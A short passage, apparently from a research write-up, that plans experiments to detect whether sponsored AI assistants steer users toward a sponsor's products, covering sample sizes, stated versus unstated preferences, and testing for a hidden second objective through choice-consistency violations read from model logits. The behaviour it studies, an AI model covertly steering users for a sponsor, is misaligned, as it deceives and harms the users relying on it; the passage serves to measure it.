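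With this much data, a sponsor-swap test on one pair could detect a shift of about 18 percentage points with 80% power, and the user-preference test could detect steering at the rates seen in the flight experiments. Comparing results for stated and unstated preferences would show whether the sponsor's influence disappears for other products, as it did for flights, once users say exactly what they want.

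The test for a second objective would be the weak part of such an experiment. In Suleymanov's three-laptop example, detecting the IIA violation took about 8,800 answers for a single comparison. Models without sponsors also violate IIA, so the experimenter would have to show that adding the sponsor made the violations larger or changed their direction. This may be feasible for open-weight models, because the experimenter can read the exact probabilities from the model's logits, as Buchanan and Foster did.
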